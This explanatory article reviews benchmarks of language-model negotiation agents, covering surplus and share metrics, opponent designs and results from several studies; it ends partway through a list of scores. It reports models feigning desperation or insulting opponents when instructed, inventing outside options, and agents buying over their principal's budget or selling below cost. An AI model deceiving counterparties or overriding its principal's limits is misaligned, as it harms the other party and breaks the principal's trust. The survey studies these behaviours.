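# How well language-model agents bargain as they become more capable: joint gains, shares and resistance to manipulation

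## What a negotiation benchmark measures

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which a computer program makes and answers offers for a person or firm, called its principal. Computer scientists have built such programs since the 1990s, but the early ones could handle only standardized offers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, removed that limit. They can read a contract, argue about it in plain language and propose new terms. Firms already use them. Walmart negotiates small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers through agents from Pactum, and sellers on the Chinese flea-market site Xianyu can let the FishBargain agent haggle for them, as Liang and Xu (2026) note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. The other party increasingly uses a language model too.

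Since 2023, researchers have tested how well language models bargain. In a typical benchmark, two agents receive private instructions on what each possible deal is worth to them, exchange messages for a few rounds, and either agree to a deal or walk away. Because the researchers set the payoffs, they can compute exactly what each side gained.

A more capable model could help its principal by finding terms worth more to everyone or by taking a larger share of the gain. The difference matters a lot to anyone bargaining against a better model than their own. But many benchmarks report one number that combines the two effects, and some choices of game or opponent make one of them impossible to detect.

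### Surplus, share and efficiency

Every party to a negotiation has an outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Negotiation textbooks call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The outside option determines the party's reservation value, the worst terms it can accept without being worse off than with no deal. For a buyer, that is the highest price worth paying. The bargaining zone is the set of deals that leave every party better off than its outside option. If the zone is empty, a sensible negotiator leaves without a deal.

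Write uᵢ for the value of a deal to party i, and bᵢ for the value of its outside option. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark that uses business-school exercises, build their measures from these two quantities:

- the surplus of party i is sᵢ = uᵢ − bᵢ;
- the joint surplus is P = Σsᵢ, the sum over all parties;
- the share of party i is pᵢ = sᵢ / P;
- efficiency is P / P*, where P* is the largest joint surplus possible in that game.

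The share has no meaning when P is zero. It also falls outside 0 to 100% when a party accepts a deal worse than its outside option.

The simplest case is a price-only game. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, gave a seller an object that cost 40 to produce and a buyer who would pay at most 60. At a price of 45, the buyer gains 15 and the seller 5, so the buyer's share is 75%. At 55, the buyer gains 5 and the seller 15, so the buyer's share is 25%. The joint surplus is (60 − x) + (x − 40) = 20 at any price x, including 38, where the buyer gains 22 and the seller loses 2.

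Adding a second issue changes this. Suppose issue A is worth 10 to the buyer and 4 to the seller, issue B is worth 4 to the buyer and 10 to the seller, the parties can divide each issue as they like, and both outside options are zero. Four possible deals look like this:

| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Joint surplus | Buyer's share | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues in half | 7 | 7 | 14 | 50% | 70% |
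| Buyer gets A, seller gets B | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 100% |
| Buyer gets A and half of B | 12 | 5 | 17 | 71% | 85% |
| Buyer gets everything | 14 | 0 | 14 | 100% | 70% |

Splitting both issues evenly looks fair but wastes 6 points. Trading A for B recovers them, because each side gives up what it values less. In the third row, a hard-bargaining buyer takes all of A and half of B. Compared with the even split, this raises the joint surplus from 14 to 17 but lowers the seller's payoff from 7 to 5, so the buyer has both created value and extracted it from the seller. Whether the deal creates value depends on the baseline, however. Compared with the full trade in the second row, it destroys 3 points, because the buyer gains 2 from the extra half of B and the seller loses 5.

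A benchmark that scores the buyer's own payoff would rank the last row highest, although a sensible seller would refuse that deal. A benchmark that scores efficiency would rank the second row highest and the first and last rows equally. Neither score alone shows whether a stronger model is good for the people it deals with.

Outside options matter as much as the terms. If the seller has another customer worth 6 points, the same contract terms produce different results: the hard bargain in the third row becomes a losing deal for the seller, and the even split leaves the seller only 1 point of surplus, compared with the buyer's 7.

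A metric's name doesn't reliably show what it measures. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a "surplus efficiency", which it computes by dividing the tested agent's own surplus by the width of the bargaining zone, counting failed negotiations as zero. In the vocabulary above, this is a share averaged over all negotiations, and it can rise without anyone else gaining.

### What a price-only game can show about welfare

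In a price-only game, the joint surplus from a deal is the gap between the buyer's and seller's reservation values, whatever the price. If they agree on a price between those values, bargaining skill affects only how the two sides split the surplus. A better model could still improve total welfare in three ways.

A more capable model could close deals that a weaker model would fail to reach. It could also avoid deals that leave one side worse off, but this raises the joint gain only when there is no bargaining zone, meaning no price that would benefit both sides. If a zone exists, a deal at a price outside it harms one principal and benefits the other by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. If a seller has costs of 60 and a buyer will pay at most 40, there is no zone, so any deal reduces the total by 20 points and the best result is to walk away.

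Finally, it could settle sooner, which helps if delay reduces profit. Liang and Xu model delay by multiplying each side's profit by a discount factor for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.9 for both sides, a joint surplus of 20 shrinks to 16.2 by round three. In their game, where a buyer and a seller bargain over both a quantity and a payment, nine models captured 95.4% of the best possible surplus before discounting and 66.2% after it. But a round of messages between two language models takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test and don't claim that firms lose a third of their gains this way.

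The agreement rate is a poor score by itself, since a model that accepts anything will reach 100%. Averaging payoffs over only the closed deals has the opposite problem, because a model that walks out of all but the best deals will score very well. One remedy is to give failed negotiations a fixed score. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) score a seller between 0 and 1 when it signs and at −0.3 when it does not. But in their game even the worst contract beats no contract, so walking away is never right, and the score cannot measure whether a model knows when to do so.

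### Self-play, cross-play and fixed opponents

What a benchmark measures also depends on the opponent. In self-play, the same model bargains on both sides, so its average share is one half regardless of its skill. If the copy playing the buyer gets a share p, the copy playing the seller gets 1 − p, and the average over both roles is (p + 1 − p) / 2 = 1/2. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in single-issue games with opposed interests, where all six models scored exactly 0.50 on the deals they closed. The models differed only in how often they reached agreement, from 10% for Cohere's Command to 88% for Anthropic's Claude 2.

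Self-play is still informative about joint surplus in games with several issues, about losing deals, and about differences between the roles. When Liang and Xu let models bargain against themselves, the buyer took on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. It is tempting to read this as a ranking of negotiators, but a 70% share for the Qwen buyer is equally what one would see if Qwen were a strong buyer or a weak seller. (The prompts for the two roles also differ, which may account for part of the tilt.)

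A second reason for caution about self-play is that the results may not carry over to other opponents. Two copies of an accommodating model may cooperate well, but a different opponent would exploit either of them. A model can also do badly against itself and well against weaker rivals. Davidson and colleagues raise both possibilities, and their data contain a mild case. Claude 2 had the highest agreement rate in self-play, 61% over all games, and was the only model whose rate fell when it played other models.

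Cross-play, in which the two sides run on different models, measures competitive strength, but only relative to the other models in the pool. Because the shares in a deal sum to one, the average share would stay at one half even if every model became twice as good at claiming value, and the leaderboard might not change. A result against one opponent is also ambiguous, because if model X gets a 70% share against model Y, X may be strong or Y may be weak. Having every model play every other model helps resolve this for shares, but it helps less for the joint surplus, which both models produce together. In the third row of the table, the buyer contributed to the extra 3 points by demanding A, and the seller contributed by conceding it.

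An agent's results also depend on its role and on who moves first. Bianchi and colleagues ran a version of the ultimatum game with several rounds of counteroffers, in which one player holds 100 dollars and the two must agree on a split or get nothing. The player who started with the money nearly always got the larger share. In their resource-trading game, the player who moved second had the advantage. If a cross-play tournament does not swap roles and turn order, its rankings will partly reflect the positions agents were assigned.

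Researchers can remove much of this noise by fixing the opponent. The cleanest option is a scripted counterpart, a program whose reservation value and concession rules they know. All models, including those released years later, then face identical conditions, and researchers can calculate what ideal play would have earned. Zhang and colleagues argue for this design because a language-model opponent is a black box, so nobody can tell which side caused a bad result. The drawback is that only one side's outcome measures a model. The script's earnings reflect its programmed rules, and a rise in joint surplus may depend on how readily the script accepts trades. If the script responds only to numbers, the test also cannot measure persuasion or manipulation.

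Some studies use a fixed opponent that can still converse. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their sellers against other GPT models, then tested every seller against the same two frozen buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. One of the smallest sellers improved its pooled score, but mostly against the GPT buyer. It scored 0.175 higher against that buyer than against Claude, while the gap for other sellers of its size was between 0.032 and 0.079. With only one buyer, the researchers would have missed or overstated the improvement, depending on which buyer they picked.

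### Which model is the stronger one

Testing whether stronger models bargain better requires a measure of strength that does not come from bargaining. Researchers use several measures, which often rank models differently: parameter count (the number of adjustable weights in a model), the model's tier in its maker's price list, its release generation, and its scores on general benchmarks.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models haggle over the prices of consumer goods, combined the resulting discounts and profits into one negotiation score, and correlated that score with each model's test results and parameter count. The correlation was 0.93 with MMLU (a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge), 0.87 with a mathematics test, 0.80 with GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), and only 0.53 with parameter count. The study covered only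 a handful of models, so the differences among the three exams mean little. The weak result for size is easier to believe because it has an obvious explanation. GPT-3.5 is a large model from an early generation, and the researchers had to use an outside estimate for GPT-4o-mini, whose true size is not public.

Parameter count is a better measure of capability within one model family, where the training recipe stays roughly constant, but even there something else tends to change with size. Tabacof and Joglekar used four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, from 2.3 to 31 billion effective parameters. The sellers' gain from training increased with model size, but about half of that increase came between the two smaller models and the two larger ones, which have a different architecture. Tabacof and Joglekar therefore decline to fit a scaling law. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) has a sounder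 design in this respect. It tests nine models in three size classes (under 3 billion parameters, 4 to 14 billion, and 15 to 70 billion), with the same three model families in each class, against a fixed set of negotiating programs.

Comparing models by tier has a similar problem. Liang and Xu compare flagship, mid-tier and baseline models from three providers, but each baseline model is also a generation older, and two of the three lack the step-by-step reasoning that all the higher-tier models have. A gap between tiers could therefore come from price class, age or reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one baseline model with reasoning, reached 98.7% efficiency, level with the flagships, while the other two reached 84.6% and 89.8%. This hints that the gap may come from reasoning rather than price class or age.

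Release order can also be a misleading guide to how well models bargain. Against the scripted counterpart used by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 0.660 of the zone, less than the 0.694 earned by its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, a small model by current standards, earned more than GPT-5.5 against the same counterpart.

General benchmark scores seem to be the best of these predictors, with some large exceptions. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran 1,737 price negotiations in which the seller's costs were 40 and the buyer's limit was 60, and counted a price above 50 as a win for the seller. Models with higher general scores tended to do better overall. Yet GPT-4-Turbo won 48% of its games as a buyer but only 8% as a seller, while the closely related GPT-4o won 64% as a seller. The set-up may partly explain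 this, because Jeon and colleagues told the models to act out personas such as "altruistic" or "cunning". A model that plays an altruistic seller faithfully will lose money, and that result reflects its obedience more than its bargaining skill.

The question can still be answered, but "more capable models negotiate better" is several claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others. For example, evidence that flagship models beat budget models from the same provider does not automatically apply to comparisons between providers or between generations.

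### The benchmarks of 2023 and 2024

The early benchmarks introduced most of these designs, but their findings about particular models are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested.

Davidson and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta on games with one or two issues, such as the terms of a rental agreement. At each turn, an agent wrote a private note listing the offers it would accept, then a public message. Agents that failed to agree within ten rounds received a payoff of zero. Meta's Llama 2 models could not complete the qualifying game. The other models rarely found the kind of trade shown in the second row of the table. In two-issue games where the sides had opposed interests but different priorities, average payoffs in completed deals were between 0.45 and 0.56, and an even split would give 0.50.

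GPT-4, the most powerful model in the group, did surprisingly badly. In self-play it reached agreement in only 28% of games and used an average of 9.6 of the ten rounds. In cross-play the older and weaker GPT-3.5 was the strongest negotiator overall, taking 61% of the payoff in single-issue games that ended in agreement, compared with 46% for GPT-4. But when the two sides had the same interests without knowing it and reached agreement, GPT-4 found nearly the best possible deal, scoring 0.99 in self-play. It therefore ranked as the best or among the worst depending on how failed negotiations were counted. The samples were small, with around 15 runs per setting for GPT-4 because of its cost.

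Bianchi and colleagues reached a different verdict with NegotiationArena, which covers the price, ultimatum and resource-trading games described above. They judged GPT-4 the best negotiator overall among GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. As a buyer, GPT-4 paid 41 on average when both sides could accept any price from 40 to 60, so it captured 95% of the joint surplus. But the ranking depended on the measure. When GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 played the trading game, GPT-4 won 76% of decided games when it moved second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it did. Yet Claude 2.1 had a much higher average payoff when moving second, 2.45 against GPT-4's 1.38. GPT-4 tended to trade many units of a plentiful resource for a few of a scarce one, even at a loss.

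NegotiationArena also produced early evidence of manipulation. When Bianchi and colleagues instructed one GPT-4 agent to beg and feign desperation, its payoffs against an ordinary GPT-4 rose by 20%. Insults were riskier because they made more negotiations collapse. In the ultimatum game, an agent told to be "cunning" and to humiliate its opponent won 82% of decided games, but its average payoff stayed at about 49 dollars, the same as without those instructions. A weak opponent's mistakes could also hurt a stronger agent. In one game, GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 an even split, GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible trade, and GPT-4, while correcting the mistake, raised its offer to 70 of its 100 dollars.

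A third study, *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), tested negotiation skills separately, through 35 tasks based on transcripts of human negotiations. The tasks included working out the other side's priorities and writing the next reply. GPT-4 led on many of them, including working out priorities. This fits NegotiationArena's ranking better than Davidson and colleagues' ranking, but no model in the study had to reach a deal.

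Nobody has tested why the two bargaining benchmarks disagreed about GPT-4, but their different rules for ending a game are a plausible cause. In NegotiationArena, one agent's acceptance closes the deal, and win rates exclude ties. Davidson and colleagues counted an agreement only if both agents' private notes matched, and scored any other outcome as zero, which penalizes a model that haggles until the last round.

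## Haggling over consumer prices

The early benchmarks used invented goods and round numbers. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues instead collected the retail prices of 100 real products (cars, electronic devices and homes) and had one model try to buy a product from another model. Stronger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers, and weaker ones more often agreed to deals that their instructions ruled out.

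### The game and its score

Both agents see the product's description and retail price, but only the seller knows the wholesale cost. Merchants rarely publish their costs, so Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate them. A Toyota Camry, for instance, had a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. The buyer also has a budget, which it must not exceed, at one of five levels. For the Camry they work out like this:

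| Budget level | Rule | Budget | Budget minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail price | $32,394 | $10,798 |
| Retail | retail price | $26,995 | $5,399 |
| Mid | halfway between retail price and cost | $24,296 | $2,700 |
| Wholesale | cost | $21,596 | $0 |
| Low | 0.8 × cost | $17,277 | −$4,319 |

If the budget is the buyer's reservation value, both agents can gain from a deal only at the top three budget levels. At the wholesale level the seller can at best break even, and at the low level both agents should walk away.

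The buyer opens the conversation, and the agents have up to 30 rounds. A separate model, GPT-4o, extracts the seller's latest price and judges whether the buyer has accepted it. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models: five from OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5), DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 50 of the products at all five budgets.

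The main score is the price reduction rate, (retail price − final price) / retail price. A higher rate favors the buyer. The rate is only a rough measure of how the two sides split the surplus, because the gap between retail price and cost varies by product. The Camry's gap is 20% of its retail price, so a 10% reduction gives the buyer half of it. On a product with a 40% gap, the same reduction would give the buyer a quarter.

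### Stronger models got better prices

On this score o3 did best in both roles, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came next, and GPT-3.5 came last. In total profit as a seller, however, GPT-4.1 led with 13.3 times GPT-3.5's profit, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 12 times. The o3 sellers held out for high prices but closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-4o-mini was a more extreme case, with the highest profit margin per sale but too few sales. GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models made many sales but earned little on each.

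The discount depended much more on the seller model than on the buyer model. The best and worst buyers were only 2.6 percentage points apart when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while the best and worst sellers were 14.9 points apart when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. One possible reason is that the recorded price always comes from the seller's messages, so a buyer can lower it only by persuading the seller to name a lower price. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

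To look at size separately, they ran six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, first against one another and then against DeepSeek-R1. In both tests the larger models obtained bigger discounts as buyers and gave away smaller ones as sellers. A separate comparison of seven pairings puts numbers on two of these sizes. It uses the 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal, with R1 on both sides as the baseline:

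| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Average payment compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | n/a |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | about 1% more |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | about 2% more |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | about 2% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.27% | about 7% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.09% | about 8% less |
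| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | about 14% less |

*The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have in an even match. That is a large loss relative to what the buyer could save, because haggling over retail goods changes only a small part of the price. The average discount fell from 6.11% to about 3%, so the weaker agents gave up roughly half of it.

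The 14% figure for sellers is a fall in the average price, though Zhu and colleagues and Stanford HAI both describe it as lost profit. Profit falls much further, because the seller's costs stay the same. On the Camry, a 6.11% discount leaves the seller a profit of about $3,750, and a 17.35% discount leaves about $715. A seller who sold at those prices would lose around 80% of the profit by using the weaker agent.

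Zhu and colleagues chose R1 as the "strong" agent because it had done well in their own negotiations, so the table shows what it costs to use a worse bargainer, which is not necessarily a less capable model. The Qwen series avoids that circularity, but its smallest models have trouble following instructions in general. Part of the improvement with size may therefore come from remembering their limits and keeping track of the offers rather than from greater skill at haggling.

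### Purchases over budget and sales below cost

The failure rates support that reading. Zhu and colleagues counted how often a buyer accepted a price above its budget and how often a seller agreed to a price below cost, as a percentage of all negotiations:

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
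| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

In an example from Stanford HAI's article, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The buyer's agent talked the seller down to $900 and bought the phone, $400 over budget.

Buyers overspent only at the three budgets below the retail price, so the Qwen2.5 7B buyer must have overspent in about one in five negotiations at those budgets. Sales below cost were most common at the low budget, which was less than the product had cost the seller. Qwen2.5 7B sold at a loss in almost 18.5% of those negotiations. Even o4-mini, which never sold at a loss at any other budget, occasionally did so at this one.

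The three weakest bargainers have the three worst rates in both columns. The pattern does not hold among the other six. The o3 and o4-mini buyers obtained some of the best discounts but went over budget more often than DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues also combined their failure measures into a single risk index, which had a correlation of −0.67 with their negotiation score. With only six models in that calculation, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

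Some buyers paid more than the retail price. This happened with every model except OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and the two DeepSeek models, mostly at the high budget. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues read, the seller often asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and after the buyer answered, the seller quoted a price near that figure. Other buyers, especially Qwen2.5 7B on a low budget, kept asking for reductions after the seller had stated a final price, until the rounds ran out.

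Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points lower with the largest budget than with the smallest, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to buyers accepting any price that fits the budget. Some of the gap follows from the budgets themselves, because a Camry buyer with the mid budget needs a discount of at least 10% to stay within it, while a buyer with the high budget can pay the full retail price.

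### Where extra value would have to come from

All of these results concern who gets the money, because the agents bargain over price alone. In a real shop, the two sides could also create value. A dealer might add a warranty that costs little to provide and is worth a lot to a nervous buyer. Zhu and colleagues instructed the model that extracted prices to ignore warranties, insurance, gifts and accessories, so the score would not have counted such a trade even if two strong agents had found one. In one worked example from the instructions, the model must record an offer of $22,900 with a $3,000 warranty included as $22,900.

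Stronger models do protect the total gain when deciding whether to trade at all, by refusing sales that should not happen. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 sellers adjusted their deal rates to the buyer's budget. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 7B closed more deals than average at every budget level, including the low one, where any deal breaks one side's limit.

How much it protects is hard to calculate, because a budget is only a rough proxy for what a product is worth to the buyer. Someone with $500 in the bank may still value a phone at $1,000. If their agent buys it for $900, they gain $100 in value but overdraw their account. An agent that exceeds the budget has disobeyed its principal, but the experiment doesn't include the buyer's valuation, which is needed to tell whether the deal destroyed value.

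### A study in which better models did not bargain better

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) appears to have found the opposite for a house sale. It compared four OpenAI models with human negotiators and concluded that the ability to negotiate "does not improve with better models".

The house had an asking price of $240,000. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, which left a surplus of $10,000 to divide. The human data came from an earlier experiment with the same house. The models were o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, all small and cheap for their time, and each bargained with itself 100 times.

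Shah and colleagues were interested in how negotiators concede as well as in the final price. People often hold firm at first, then give ground quickly, then hold firm again. To capture this, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer at turn x. The parameter d is the price at the center of the curve, b is half the distance the negotiator is willing to move, a is the speed of the movement, and c sets when it happens. They then calculated two measures from the curve:

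- Burstiness, written τ, is |a| × b, after rescaling both parameters to run from 0 to 1. It is high when a negotiator makes large concessions quickly.
- The Concession-Rigidity Index is 1 − 1.32 / (|a|T), where T is the number of turns. The term 1.32 / |a| is the width of the steep part of the curve. In a six-turn negotiation with a = 1, the steep part lasts 1.32 turns and the index is 0.78, which means one short burst of concessions. With a = 0.3 it lasts 4.4 turns and the index is 0.27, which means steady concessions.

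The results below are from negotiations in which the parties could talk freely. The buyer's share is (235 − price) / 10, with the price in thousands of dollars.

| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's share | Burstiness, buyer / seller | Rigidity, buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | $230,000 | 50% | 0.39 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 65% | 0.29 / 0.49 | 0.39 / 0.61 |
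| o4-mini | $226,300 | 87% | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.11 / 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 0.18 / 0.47 | 0.01 / 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 0.27 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.74 |

The human pairs settled on prices in the middle. Model sellers followed roughly the same pattern of concessions as human sellers but ended up with far less, and model buyers behaved quite unlike human buyers. Results were nearly identical when the parties could exchange only numbers.

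The curve measures are an unreliable guide to skill. These negotiations lasted five or six turns on average, which is very little data for fitting a curve with four parameters. The rigidity index can also mislead. GPT-4.1-mini's buyer scored almost zero, which Shah and colleagues take as a sign that it was too compliant, yet it typically bought the house at the seller's minimum, the best price a buyer could get. A buyer that opens at $225,000 and stays there has a nearly flat curve, which can score as flexible.

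Shah and colleagues also varied each side's bargaining power, for example by giving the buyer other houses to choose from or a family in urgent need of a home. The models mostly did not respond to these changes. With full information about the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in five of them, including the one with a strong buyer. This is the study's most worrying result for anyone who wants an agent to make use of a good outside option. But the buyer's instructions in these scenarios named $225,000 as the target price, so a buyer that opened there was following them. The human data come only from the original scenario, so they cannot show how people would have used the same advantages.

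Two of the models also lied about their alternatives more often than people did. By the researchers' count, o4-mini invented an outside option 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for humans. The other two models did so less often than humans. Listening and asking sympathetic questions was the most common human strategy, making up 30% of the strategies humans used but less than 5% of those used by any model.

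### Whether the two results conflict

Both studies tested o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues found that o4-mini was among the best bargainers and that GPT-4o-mini lost too many sales as a seller. In the house sale, both models, as buyers, took most or all of the surplus from an identical seller.

These findings are compatible, because a lopsided price in self-play does not show whether the model is a strong buyer or a weak seller. The human pairs also did not create more value by splitting evenly. Shah and colleagues show that the more advanced of these four models were no closer to the human pattern of an even split reached through bursts of concessions. Zhu and colleagues show that stronger models get better prices from weaker ones. The findings would conflict only if o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o-mini when the two negotiated over the house, and Shah and colleagues did not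 test that pairing.

The sample is also too narrow to support a general claim about better models. It contains four small models from one company and no flagship. The study includes no ranking of the four by capability. If o4-mini counts as the strongest because it reasons step by step before answering, the results show no trend in either direction, since it came second to GPT-4.1-nano in closeness to the human price.

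### Newer models close every deal

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the newest models in both studies came out in the first half of 2025. In *AgenticPay*, Liu, Gu and Song (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in November or December 2025. They also tested two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their benchmark has 111 tasks, from selling a used phone to selling a business, with one or more buyers, sellers and products. To reach an agreement, both sides must name the same price within 20 rounds. In the main test, each model played all the roles.

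| Model | Deals closed | Average rounds | Global score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 3.7 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 4.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 3.8 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3% | 7.8 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | 15.0 | 32.5 |

The column of closed deals is evidence that capability can raise the joint surplus even when price is the only issue. Three models closed every task at a valid price, so every task must have had a bargaining zone, and each failure by the smaller models lost an available gain. In 46% of Llama's failed negotiations and 43% of Qwen's, the two sides had at some point been no more than 5 apart on price. But because every task has a bargaining zone, the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would refuse a bad deal, and accepting bad deals was how the weaker models in the consumer study did the most damage.

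The global score measures something else. For a deal in round t, where the buyer's share is r and the seller's is 1 − r, it is:

0.99^(t−1) × (45 + 55 × 4r(1 − r))

An even split in the first round scores 100. A split of 75 to 25 scores 86, and a deal in which one side takes everything scores 45, although the joint surplus is the same in all three. Each extra round lowers the score by only 1%. The score therefore rewards reaching a deal and splitting it evenly. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both closed every deal at nearly the same speed, so the 5-point gap between their scores comes almost entirely from how they split the surplus. Their separate buyer and seller scores imply that the seller took roughly 60% of the surplus in Claude's deals and 70% in GPT-5.2's. Claude's deals were therefore more balanced, but that doesn't make Claude a better agent for either the buyer or the seller.

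Liu and colleagues also let the models play one another in the simplest setting, with one buyer, one seller and one product. Their buyer and seller scores replace the term for evenness with the agent's own share, so here a hard bargainer gains points:

| Model | Score as seller | Score as buyer | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 57.6 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 56.4 | 100% |
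| GPT-5.2 | 81.7 | 54.8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.4 | 39.2 | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 52.7 | 87.5% |

The three leading models are within 3 points of one another in each role, and with only one run per task, differences that small mean little. The gap between them and the smaller models is wide but varies by role. Qwen3-14B sold as well as the leaders but bought much worse, while Llama was close to the leaders as a buyer and far behind as a seller. Llama also closed many more deals here than when it bargained with itself, where it closed 51%. The simpler tasks may explain some of the improvement, but a capable partner probably also helped to settle the last few dollars between offers.

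All five models did better as sellers than as buyers, the top three by at least 26 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain more sales talk than advice on buying. But buyers took between 65% and 100% of the surplus in the house sale, which makes a general bias toward sellers doubtful. The instructions and opening prices seem at least as likely to determine which role has the advantage.

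Instructions also had a large effect in AgenticPay. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 different personalities, the global score was 92.7 for an aggressive seller facing a budget-conscious buyer. It was 44.1 when the same seller faced a "busy professional", because that buyer conceded too early. The gap of almost 49 points is roughly nine times the difference between Claude and GPT-5.2.

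## Scripted and rule-based opponents: TERMS-Bench

In AgenticPay, changing the buyer's personality affected the score far more than changing the model did. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove this influence in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* by scripting the counterpart, so they can trace a bad result to the model under test.

### How the programmed counterpart bargains

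The agent and the program haggle over one price between 0 and 100 for up to ten rounds, and neither may take back a concession. The agent is told its own reservation value but not the program's type, which has three parts: reservation value, urgency (from 0 to 1), and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

The program never accepts an offer worse than its reservation value. For better offers, the probability of acceptance rises with the value of the offer, the program's urgency and the number of rounds already played. If it doesn't accept, it usually moves part of the way toward its reservation value:

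new price = old price − λ × (old price − reservation value) + random noise

The fraction λ starts at 0.12 and rises by up to 0.28 with urgency. It is lower for an aggressive program and higher for a conciliatory one. It also falls if the agent has just made a large concession, so an agent that concedes quickly gets less in return. Suppose a neutral seller has a reservation value of 50, an urgency of 0.5 and a last price of 80. If the agent has held firm, λ is 0.26 and the next price is about 72. If the agent has just conceded enough to cut λ to 0.16, the next price is about 75.

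The program chooses each move, and GPT-5.2 then puts it into words. The program's choices depend on the agent's prices, not on the agent's arguments.

Each model plays the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. A bargaining zone exists in 1,200 of them but not in the other 600. The program comes in six versions. Some express their stance in the tone of their messages and others stay neutral. One adds a lot of random noise, and another is hostile and applies pressure.

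### One negotiation and its scores

In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 was the seller, with a reservation value of 49.6, and the program would pay up to 82.6. Claude opened with "I believe 88 is a fair starting point" and came down to 83 in the second round, but both prices were above the program's limit. In the fourth round Claude offered 79, pointed out that the two sides were less than a dollar apart, and got the deal. Its gain was 79 − 49.6 = 29.4 out of a possible 33, a share of 89%.

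Zhang and colleagues turn such results into six main scores:

- The agreement rate is the fraction of negotiations with a bargaining zone that end in a deal.
- Surplus efficiency is the agent's average share in those negotiations, with failures counted as zero.
- Surplus given agreement is the average share in closed deals only. Multiplying it by the agreement rate gives surplus efficiency.
- Belief error compares the agent's stated guesses about the program's type with the truth. It averages the errors for reservation value, urgency and stance, and zero is perfect.
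- The false agreement rate is the fraction of negotiations without a bargaining zone that still end in a deal.
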